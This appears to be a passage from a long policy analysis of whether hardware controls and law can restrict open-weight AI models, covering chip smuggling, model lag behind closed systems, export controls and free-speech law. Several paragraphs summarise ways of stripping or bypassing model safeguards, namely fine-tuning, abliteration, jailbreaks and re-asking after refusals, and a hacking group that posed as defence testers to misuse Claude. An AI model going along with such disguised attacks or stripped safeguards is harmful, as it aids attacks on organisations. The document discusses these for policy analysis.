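Most of these chips can't have a lock added later. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) says that current hardware lacks the proposed mechanisms, and that engineers can add them only to chips that already have suitable firmware. Even where an update would work, owners could choose not to install it, as a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), acknowledges.

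However, regulators may still be able to find unlocked chips. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A regulator could inspect their data centres or require the companies to check their customers. The other 29% comes to nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, and its owners are harder to list.

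Many supporters of hardware rules expect growth to solve the problem, because old chips soon become a small part of the total. Suppose computing power grows by a factor of g each year, every new chip has a lock and no old chip wears out. After t years, the unlocked share is

1 / gᵗ

If computing power grows 2.5-fold each year (g = 2.5), the share after four years is 1/39, or about 2.6%. If it only doubles, the share is 6.3%. If it grows 3.3-fold, Epoch AI's average since 2022, the share is 0.8%.

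Old chips fall behind even faster at running AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Newer chips have better memory and faster connections, so the world's capacity for this work grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, by Epoch AI's measure. At that rate, the old chips would supply 0.2% of that capacity after four years.

But the amount of unlocked computing power would shrink only as chips failed or were scrapped. If locks had started at the end of 2025, the 2.6% left unlocked after four years would be the same 20 million H100-equivalents as at the start, before counting those losses. If a tenth of the chips were lost each year, about two-thirds would remain.

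Delaying the locks until the end of 2028 would leave more than 15 times as much computing power unlocked. At 2.5-fold annual growth, the world would have about 310 million H100-equivalents by then. The unlocked share four years after the locks started would again be 2.6%, but of a much larger total.

The share of hardware outside the rules matters more for a rule about training the best models, while the total amount matters more for a rule about running downloaded ones. Old chips can run downloaded models for as long as they work, and they can also help with training alongside newer chips. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* notes that training methods increasingly work across mixed hardware, so a developer could combine registered and unregistered chips and cross a legal threshold without the regulator knowing.

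Gomes thinks a long transition is acceptable. He compares it to the phase-out of leaded petrol and of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, when governments set stricter standards for new products and tolerated the old ones for years. The comparison works for harms that depend on total use, since halving the lead in petrol removes about half the lead from exhaust fumes. It works less well for a model that could help design a weapon, because a single running copy may be enough to cause the harm.

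### Smuggled chips

Some unlocked chips are outside the jurisdiction of the country that controls their export. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. A smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then find a buyer, so researchers can count chips at either step.

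Prosecutors and journalists have alleged that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. Two cases make up about 90% of these. In one, prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 GPUs, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000. Most of the allegations have not been tested in court. Epoch AI discounted the total, then scaled it up to account for undiscovered smuggling, which gave a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

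Epoch AI also made an estimate from the buyers' end. It multiplied the number of Chinese sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, and got 700,000 chips. This is fairly close to its supply estimate, but both depend on a guess about what investigators missed. For the supply estimate, Epoch AI assumed that about a quarter of diverted chips are detected, partly because that is the detection rate for tax evasion. It considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

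Other evidence suggests smuggling on a large scale. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though it called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI's collection also includes trade data for 2024 and 2025, in which China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

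The trade includes gaming cards as well as data-centre chips. On 1 October 2026 US authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business. *5G CATS* (2026) describes an indictment alleging that more than $300 million of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore, and that some contained A100s and H100s while others contained RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 gaming cards. An exemption for gaming cards would therefore cover hardware that buyers already put in servers.

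Smuggling would be less of a problem if chips had working locks. A smuggled chip that needed a new licence every week would soon stop working without one, wherever it was. The chips smuggled so far have no such lock, and neither do the H20s that Nvidia sold legally to China before April 2025, which add the equivalent of about 220,000 H100s.

### Chinese accelerators

A country outside the scheme can also make its own chips. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, made about 800,000 of its Ascend accelerators in 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips would have the computing power of 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's 2026 output would equal 23 million H100s, so Huawei's would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range.

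*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reaches similar figures. Even on generous assumptions about Huawei's factories, it estimates Huawei's output at 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

Memory is the main limit. The best AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, made of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor, and Chinese companies can't yet make much of it. Huawei has relied on stockpiled foreign memory, smuggled memory and a slower substitute. If it could use only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

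Based on these percentages, China will probably struggle to match American companies in total computing power. That would be less of an obstacle to running downloaded models, because running one requires only modest amounts of arithmetic and enough memory to hold the model. An American rule alone couldn't cover Ascend chips, and a treaty could do so only if China agreed to put the same locks in its own products.

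### How much memory a model needs

The memory needed for a model's weights, in bytes, is

number of weights × bits per weight / 8

Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, reportedly has 1.05 trillion weights. At 4 bits each, they take up 525 gigabytes. Seven 80-gigabyte chips could hold them and leave 35 gigabytes for working memory, where the chips keep intermediate results for the text they are processing. The working memory needed grows with the length of the text and the number of users. A standard server has eight such chips, which would leave 115 gigabytes free. At 16 bits per weight, the weights alone would need 27 chips, so quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits, reduces the hardware from four servers to one.

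Epoch AI's central estimate is that 466,000 chips have been smuggled. If each had 80 gigabytes of memory, together they could hold about 66,000 copies of the model. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips, or 750,000, are a version with 128 gigabytes of the slower memory. Five of those could hold one copy, so all of them could hold 150,000. They could run the model, but they would generate text slowly because Huawei designed this version mainly for processing prompts.

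A smaller model fits on a consumer card. Google DeepMind released the weights of a 31-billion-weight version of Gemma 4 in April 2026. At 4 bits, it takes up

31 billion × 4 / 8 = 15.5 gigabytes

An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, so the model would fill about half of it. The model would also fit on the older 24-gigabyte RTX 3090 that Barlow and colleagues used for their London scan reports. Mistral Large 4 would need 17 RTX 5090s to hold its weights, and they would spend much of their time passing data to one another over slow connections.

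Epoch AI's figure of 20 million covers data-centre chips, not gaming and workstation cards. Card makers sell tens of millions of graphics cards in a typical year, but most have too little memory for a model of this size. If even one in a hundred had enough, that would add hundreds of thousands of suitable cards a year.

### What a single machine lacks

A home computer with one good card isn't especially slow for one person. To write each token, the card has to read all of the model's weights from memory. An RTX 5090 can read about 1.8 terabytes a second, so for the 15.5-gigabyte version of Gemma the limit is

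1,800 / 15.5 ≈ 116 tokens per second

which is much faster than anyone can read.

A data centre can handle many more requests at once than a single card can. When 100 users send requests together, its chips can read the weights once and generate a token for each user. This takes a lot of working memory, and a single card has little to spare. A cluster of 10,000 chips could hold more than 1,400 copies of Mistral Large 4, each serving dozens of users. A person with one card can run a handful of conversations at most, with a weaker model.

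That seriously limits some kinds of misuse. In its tests of simulated cyberattacks, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) let each model use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. A card writing 100 tokens a second would take more than 11 days to write that many, although many of the tokens are probably text the model reads, which is faster. Someone attacking a single company might accept the wait, but attacking 10,000 companies in a weekend would require a data centre.

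### How far behind are downloadable models?

The models people can download are only months behind closed models, so old or small hardware matters much more than it would if they were years behind. Researchers usually measure the gap by finding the closed model that performs about as well as a new open one, then counting the months between their release dates.

Epoch AI uses an index that combines many tests. Two government bodies have also run their own tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave the four-to-seven-month figure that Semafor reported. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai, a company in Beijing, makes GLM-5.2 and its successor, GLM-5.3.

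| Measured by | Test | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average since January |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months for GLM-5.2, 5 for DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months for GLM-5.2, longer for DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| CAISI, 2026 | General capability | About 6 months for GLM-5.2, about 8 for DeepSeek V4 Pro |
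| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | About 4 months for GLM-5.2 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 |

AISI found a wider gap, of 6 to 10 months, for earlier open models released between January and September 2025. It trusts its short tasks more than its simulated attacks because it had 70 short tasks and far fewer simulations. One simulation is a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier and then stalled, but AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked hacking skill or couldn't sustain a long plan.

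These figures may make open models look better than they are. A forum analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not. CAISI's results fit this pattern. On GPQA, a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 and the closed model Claude Opus 4.8 both scored about 91%. On CAISI's own unpublished programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 61%.

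The lag for consumer cards is slightly longer. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for one gaming card matched the performance of the best models within a year. A copy of the study on Longterm Wiki gives a lag of 6 to 12 months for a single RTX 5090 running models of up to 40 billion weights. Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so the practical lag may be somewhat longer. It repeated the finding that December in its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Its *Open-weight models* page, with entries up to late October 2026, still lists the finding as the latest figure for consumer cards.

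If the pattern continues, an ability that first worries regulators in January could be available in a downloadable model by summer or autumn, and in one that runs on a gaming card by early the following year. The pattern may not continue, and AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

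AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, during which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses. Months are enough time to fix weaknesses in a browser, but strictly separating verified from unverified hardware would take years. By then, several generations of open models would already be in circulation.

### No provider to notice misuse

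When people use a closed model, the company that runs it can watch for misuse. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had caught a hacking group, which it believed was Chinese state-sponsored, using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The hackers had split the work into small tasks that looked innocent and told the model they were testing a client's defences. Anthropic spent about ten days investigating, banned the accounts and warned the victims. The attackers succeeded in only a few cases.

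Anthropic could see the pattern across accounts even if no single request looked suspicious. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own server, nobody could have seen that pattern. The victims might still have noticed the intrusion, and investigators could have traced it in the usual ways, but there would have been no warning from the model's provider and no account to ban.

Some monitoring is still possible after a model's weights are released. Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies because they don't want to buy a server, and those companies can monitor their customers. But someone who wants to avoid monitoring has a reason to buy their own server.

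The safeguards inside a model are weaker protection. Gomes cites an AISI finding that training on a few dozen examples can remove them within minutes. Another technique, abliteration, edits the weights directly to suppress refusals. An attacker may not need either technique. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved writing working attacks on software, and it never refused. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, and the testers responded by repeating the request.

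Gomes points out that the cheap fine-tuning attack on safeguards also worked on a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune through its servers. But OpenAI can at least screen the training examples that customers send it.

### Smaller violations, and more of them

Rules about training target large computing clusters. A cluster of 10,000 H100s uses many megawatts of electricity, needs industrial cooling and requires staff who might tell others about it. An eight-chip server that can run Mistral Large 4 uses only about 10 kilowatts and fits in a cupboard. A gaming card uses about as much power as a small electric heater.

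Misuse also costs little. One of AISI's simulated attacks cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 for the Claude models they matched or trailed. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. An authority is unlikely to detect so little computing from electricity bills.

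Many small violations are much harder to eliminate than one large one. Suppose 100 people each run a forbidden model on a separate server, and the authority has a 95% chance of finding each one. On average it will find 95 of them. But the chance of finding all 100 is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%

Stopping 95% of violations would be an excellent result if the danger came from total computing power, as with secret training or huge numbers of simultaneous attacks, but a failure if one person could do the harm with a single answer from a model.

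The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute relies largely on ordinary police work to find unregistered chips. It suggests sting operations, rewards or protection for whistleblowers, and monitoring of smugglers and repair shops. These methods suit a black market where some companies order 200 or 300 chips at a time, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected. They would be disproportionate for someone with a second-hand gaming card, and since gamers own millions of identical cards, having one isn't evidence of a violation.

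### Would strict rules push people to unverified machines?

Gomes argues that restrictions could make this problem worse. If using AI legally becomes difficult and nobody offers a supervised alternative, he expects people to turn to unofficial tools, foreign providers and smuggled chips, which would leave regulators able to see less than before.

If even a small share of harmless organisations moved to unverified hardware, the dangerous ones could become harder to identify. Suppose 10,000 organisations run their own models and 20 of them intend harm. If only those 20 use unverified hardware, every organisation an inspector finds there is worth investigating. If slow approval drives 2% of the others there too, about 200 harmless organisations join them, and only one in 11 of the organisations there intends harm.

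Gomes offers three pieces of evidence that people evade restrictions. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Hugging Face grew to more than two million public models. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools.

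None of this shows how many people would move to unverified hardware. At $25,000 a chip, roughly the price in two of Epoch AI's smuggling cases, $160 million would buy 6,400 chips, or about 0.03% of the 20 million H100-equivalents. Hugging Face's growth shows that people want open models, but downloading them was legal at the time, so it doesn't show what a restriction would do. The survey counts any organisation where at least one employee broke the rule, so it doesn't measure how many employees did. Those employees were also using public tools, most of which run on a provider's servers, so they moved towards computers that a company can monitor.

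The H20 offers a better test of Gomes's view that legal access draws buyers back. Nvidia sold China almost $18 billion of these chips between introducing them in 2024 and the American restriction of April 2025, or about $3.6 billion a quarter if sales were steady. The Financial Times then reported that more than $1 billion of AI chips reached China illegally between April and July, equal to about 28% of the lost H20 sales by value. When the United States lifted the restriction in July, demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall, which supports Gomes's view.

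The 28% is only a rough guide. Smuggling was already under way before April, and many of the smuggled chips were more powerful than the H20, so some of that trade would have happened anyway, but reporters probably missed some of it. The case also involved a ban on buying chips, in a country where selling smuggled ones is legal. A slow approval process in Germany would be a much milder restriction, and a hospital there would risk far more by breaking the law.

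Smuggling isn't a realistic option for the Erlangen hospital. But if the rules covered its workstation cards and exempted gaming cards, it could buy two gaming cards and legally keep running its model. Much of the shift Gomes predicts might come from respectable users moving to exempt hardware in this way. Gomes proposes making the supervised option more attractive, for example by subsidising access to monitored cloud services. That would help a university with no chips of its own, but not the hospital, which runs its own model to keep patient letters in the building.

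## Can the law restrict copies of weights that are already public?

The law can make copies of public weights harder to find and riskier to use, but nobody has found a legal way to get them all back, as developers learned before governments did.

### Attempts to take weights back

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, and offered the files only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the models through BitTorrent, a system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another. Meta sent takedown notices about copies on sites such as GitHub, but BitTorrent has no central site that could act on such a notice. Within about a week of the leak, a programmer released software that ran the smallest model on a laptop. That July, Meta published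 the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

Withdrawing a model after a deliberate release is harder still, because the licence usually gives users the right to share it. In April 2024 a team at Microsoft published WizardLM-2 and soon took it down, explaining that it had missed a required test for toxic output. Users who had saved the files put them back online. The team had released some versions under the Apache licence, which lets anyone redistribute the files and doesn't let the publisher withdraw that permission. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the similarly permissive MIT licence in June 2026, according to The National Law Review.

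Even after a leak, a developer may not be able to use copyright to restrict copies of its weights. Meta assumed in its takedown notices that it owned the copyright in LLaMA's weights, but copyright protects human authorship, and a training process computed the weights.

A developer can't fix the copies remotely either. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that jailbreaking, which means wording requests so that the model ignores its rules, can bypass safeguards just as fine-tuning can. Meta can publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch to it.

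### Publishing, hosting, downloading and running

Meyers (2026) asks in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The answer depends on which of four acts the ban covers.

| Act | Whom the law has to reach | Effect once copies are in circulation |
|---|---|---|
| **Publishing** | The developer, in whichever country it works | Stops later models but leaves existing copies alone |
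| **Hosting** | Download sites, and cloud companies that run the model for customers | Removes the easiest copies to find and the versions people rent |
| **Downloading** | Everyone with an internet connection | Deters people who worry about breaking the law |
| **Running** | Everyone with a copy and a suitable chip | Binds companies, hospitals and public bodies, but few private users |

A rule on publishing weights would require watching the fewest people, since only a handful of companies can train a leading model. But the United States can't easily enforce such a rule against a developer in Beijing, and a government has only one chance to act on each model, before its weights are published.

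Hosting is the most practical target after release. A 2024 US law took this approach to TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. It set penalties of up to $5,000 per American user for app stores and hosting companies, but none for the users. At the deadline in January 2025, Apple and Google removed the app from their stores and TikTok briefly shut down its American service. Copies already on people's phones stopped working because they depended on TikTok's servers. A copy of GLM-5.2 on a company's own machine would keep working because it doesn't depend on Z.ai.

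Rules on downloading and running a model have to apply to individuals. If Germany banned a model, the Erlangen hospital would delete it, but somebody planning a crime would have much less reason to comply.

### The export exclusion for published technology

US export rules generally do not cover technology and software that somebody has "published", meaning made available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. Posting a file on a public website counts as publishing it. The exclusion protects ordinary research, because without it a scientist might need a licence before putting a paper online where foreigners could read it.

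The government can narrow this exclusion, as it did in 2020. Since then, the exclusion has not covered certain files posted online that a 3D printer or an automated milling machine can use directly to make the main parts of a gun. Officials could write a similar exception for weights. That would give them power over American developers who had not yet posted a model, but it would do little about the copies of Llama that people already have.

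The Commerce Department's first controls on model weights exempted published ones. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, from January 2025, created a category for weights, 4E091, alongside its better-known limits on chip exports. The category covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s would need about 290 days to do that much computation. The rule excluded open-weight models of any size, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*.

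Exporters of the controlled weights needed a licence for every destination, and Commerce would normally refuse one outside a short list of allies. The rule also applied to weights trained in other countries if the data centre was built around American chips.

Under this exemption, a developer outside the United States that trained a very large model on Nvidia chips could have needed American permission to send the private weights to one foreign customer, but not to post them for everyone. Gomes calls this the open-weight paradox and argues that it left most open AI development outside the controls. The exemption was still defensible, because Commerce judged at the time that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks, and a licence requirement for files that anyone can download would have been nearly impossible to enforce.

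The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025 without repealing it. According to the National Law Review, the "rescission" consisted of a press release and an instruction not to enforce the rule, so the text stayed in the regulations. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the decision not to enforce was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the rule because it remained legally in effect. Commerce said it would formally rescind the rule when it issued a replacement, which it planned to do by the end of September 2026.

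### Switching off a hosted model

On 12 June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it can stop a model that runs only on its developer's servers. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 three days earlier. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a particular export needs a licence. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* reports that a concern about jailbreaks apparently prompted the letter, after a phone call from Amazon's chief executive.

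The letter covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and required a licence before any foreign person could use them, inside or outside the United States. Export law has long treated giving controlled technology to a foreign national in America as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic disabled both models for every customer because it couldn't check each user's nationality in real time. A second letter on 26 June exempted some trusted partners. Fable came back on 1 July with extra safeguards, but in July Mythos was still limited to approved American institutions.

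The legal theory behind the order is open to question, because users of a hosted model only send and receive text, and the weights stay where they are. Commerce had said in earlier guidance that renting out computing power was not in itself an export of the computer. But the order worked without a court testing the theory, because one company controlled every copy and chose to obey.

If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 9 June instead, one person with a one-gigabit connection could have shared about 40 copies of a model the size of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 in the three days before the letter arrived. Commerce could still have ordered Anthropic to stop serving the model, but that would have cut off Anthropic's customers without affecting anyone who had downloaded the weights.

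A similar letter to an American cloud company that hosts GLM-5.2 would have a weaker legal basis, because Z.ai has already published that model and the export rules generally exclude published technology.

### Measures against Chinese open models

A month after the Fable order, policymakers in Washington were arguing about models they couldn't switch off. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. The National Law Review reports that Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to top a major coding leaderboard. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring advanced Nvidia chips and of improperly training a new model on the outputs of another company's model, a practice called distillation.

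These accusations concern how Moonshot made the model. A ban based on them wouldn't cover an equally dangerous model whose developer had bought its chips legally and used its own data.

The most familiar of the responses that officials and commentators discussed is putting a developer on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Commerce added Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, in January 2025. Seventeen months later the company published GLM-5.2, which US government evaluators judged "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at the time. Listing may have made the work slower or more expensive, but it restricts what Americans send to a company, so it doesn't stop the company from publishing its own weights.

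An article in Lawfare describes a proposal to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, which would have a more immediate effect. In mid-2026, Chinese models handled about 61% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. American hosts would probably drop the Chinese models quickly. Their customers could switch to an American model, but they could also use a foreign host or run the Chinese models themselves, and the US government would then see less of what they did.

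Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Sanctions can stop Americans from paying a company or signing contracts with it, but a free download involves neither. Congress has also barred presidents from using the main sanctions law to restrict imports of "information or informational materials", such as books, films and recordings. No court appears to have decided whether model weights count as such materials.

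The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* summarises a New York Times report that the White House preferred bans on specific models to a blanket ban. A selective ban would leave most users alone, but it would have to define the banned model. Alibaba's Qwen models have passed a billion downloads and form the base of about 40% of new adapted models on Hugging Face. The United Arab Emirates built its K2 Think model on Qwen, and Singapore moved its SEA-LION model to a Qwen base. A ban on Qwen and everything descended from it would therefore cover two friendly governments' projects, but users could evade a ban on Alibaba's files alone by changing a few weights and renaming the result.

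In January 2025, nine days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a much broader bill that would have prohibited imports of AI technology developed in China. It would also have banned exports of American AI technology to China, joint research and some investment. Critics pointed out that downloading DeepSeek's weights could count as an import and, under the bill's penalties, might lead to up to 20 years in prison. Those penalties could have applied even to a student who downloaded R1 for a class project. The bill doesn't appear to have advanced.

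At a closed meeting on 4 August, however, administration officials told leading AI companies that a new voluntary programme of government safety tests would not include their Chinese rivals' open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Anthropic's chief executive had wanted mandatory reviews for both open and closed models, while more than 230 companies and organisations had signed a letter opposing broad restrictions on open ones.

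Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues against both banning open models and exempting them from review, on the grounds that their ordinary use carries foreseeable risks too. Government evaluators can test published weights without permission, as they did with GLM-5.2. But testing an open model before release is far more useful than testing it afterward, because that is the last chance to keep it from spreading.

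China can stop Chinese labs from publishing weights, which Washington cannot do. In July its commerce ministry was reportedly discussing tighter export controls with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, possibly including limits on sending weights abroad, according to Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, reads a Chinese proposal for new controls as a sign that Beijing wants to be able to stop the flow of weights abroad, though it isn't doing so now. If China used this power, it could limit future open models more than any of the American measures.

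As of early December 2026, no general US ban on publishing, downloading or running open-weight models appears to be in force, although some government agencies forbid particular Chinese models on official devices. The Commerce Department issued a rule on chips in November. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, Chris McGuire, a former White House official, divides it into measures against smuggling, limits on renting computing power to Chinese companies, and controls on the manufacture of Chinese chip designs abroad. None of these restricts copies of weights.

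### Recall under the EU AI Act

European law puts duties on whoever releases a general-purpose model and relaxes some of them for open models. A developer that publishes its weights under a free and open-source licence, with information about the model's design and use, is exempt from the AI Act's requirement to prepare technical documentation. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Their developers have to assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the model secure, whether or not they publish it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties, and it can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall could end official downloads and hosted versions in Europe,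 but the Commission is no more able than Meta was to reach saved copies. These rules probably have little effect on the Erlangen hospital, because under the Commission's guidelines someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the change took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

### Are weights speech?

In the United States, any law against publishing weights would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when posting encryption software online counted as exporting it and required a licence.

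Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued because he wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that his source code was speech and the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. The court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again. In 2000, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

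The DVD case of 2001 shows that protecting code as speech may achieve little. The court accepted that the decryption program DeCSS was speech, but it also recognised that the program unlocked films. Because the law targeted that function, the court applied intermediate scrutiny, which required the government to show an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and a restriction that didn't burden substantially more speech than necessary. The court upheld the ban. Laws that target a message face strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and the least restrictive means, and few of them pass.

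Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code is. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas, whereas weights mainly work as instructions for a machine. A programmer can learn how DVD encryption worked by reading DeCSS, but would learn little from reading a model's eight billion weights. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. If so, the government could restrict a weights file much more easily than a paper explaining how to train the model.

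Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* uses the same reasoning to defend a limit on transmitting dangerous weights. The limit would target what the weights enable, and the article notes that courts have upheld such restrictions even for source code.

Another essay in Lawfare takes the opposite view. It argues that language models have a strong claim to count as "pure speech" and receive strict scrutiny because they are models of expressive activity. It concludes that lawmakers should be careful about exactly what they regulate, not that AI is beyond regulation.

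The First Amendment protects digital films, even though a film file is a long string of numbers that no human reads, so the unreadability of weights doesn't by itself settle whether they are protected. But a film file reproduces something its makers chose to express, while a model's weights can produce text on almost any subject, most of which its developer never imagined. The argument for treating weights as functional seems stronger in this respect, although courts haven't settled the question.

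The government's reasons for a ban may matter as much as how courts classify weights. A ban on models that score above some level on tests of weapons knowledge would target function, like the law in the DVD case, while a ban on Chinese models because they repeat Beijing's view of Taiwan would target content. Moonshot has no First Amendment rights in China, but Americans have a right to receive foreign ideas. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad.

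The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law in January 2025, mainly because the app could pass data about 170 million American users to China. A model running on someone's own server needn't send any data to its developer, so the government would need a different justification for banning copies of the weights. It would also have to explain how much a ban would help while copies remained available from foreign sites, since a restriction with little effect is harder to justify as necessary.

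### What a licensing scheme would need

A requirement to get permission before publishing is a prior restraint, which American courts distrust more than punishment afterwards. *Gov't hits kill switch on Anthropic!* (2026), from the free-speech newsletter The Eternally Radical Idea, described the June order as a prior restraint and objected that the government had not told the public what the threat was or which law it was using.

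In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any regime for licensing them should include First Amendment protections even so. This seems sensible, because a scheme that met the First Amendment standard would be valid whether or not weights are speech.

The usual safeguards required of a licensing scheme come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Supreme Court case about film censorship. The censor had to decide within a short, fixed time. To block a film, the censor had to go to court and prove that the law didn't protect the film, and the court had to rule promptly. In other cases the Supreme Court has required clear standards, so that an official can't refuse a licence out of dislike for the speaker. The panel in Bernstein's case found that the encryption rules failed on all these points, because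 they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final answer and didn't allow proper court review.

For weights, this might mean that an agency has 60 days to test a model against published limits, after which the developer can release it unless the agency persuades a judge to intervene. The deadline would be difficult for the agency, because testing takes time and a missed danger can't be corrected after publication. But without a deadline, a developer could wait indefinitely while a foreign competitor published something similar.

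The June order had none of these protections. Commerce sent an unpublished letter, and the export control statute exempts most such decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, but with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and a way for Congress to overrule the decision. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* suggests borrowing from existing safety regimes, including aircraft design certification and the staged approval of medicines.

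Until Congress passes a law of this kind, Vagle sees export control as the only realistic tool for regulating open weights, according to a summary in Dog Shirt Daily's *A Great Molasses Flood Update*. He considers a court case over export control dangerous for both sides, because the government might be unable to regulate the release of weights at all in the near term if it lost, and could restrict models with few checks if it won.

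### Where export controls still work

Khawam thinks controls on the weights themselves face both legal and practical obstacles, and he expects open-weight models to remain widely available whatever the United States does. According to Dog Shirt Daily's *Off to Cause a Kerfuffle*, he argues that export controls can still reduce the risks at particular points, such as the supply of computing power and the services that help people customise models.

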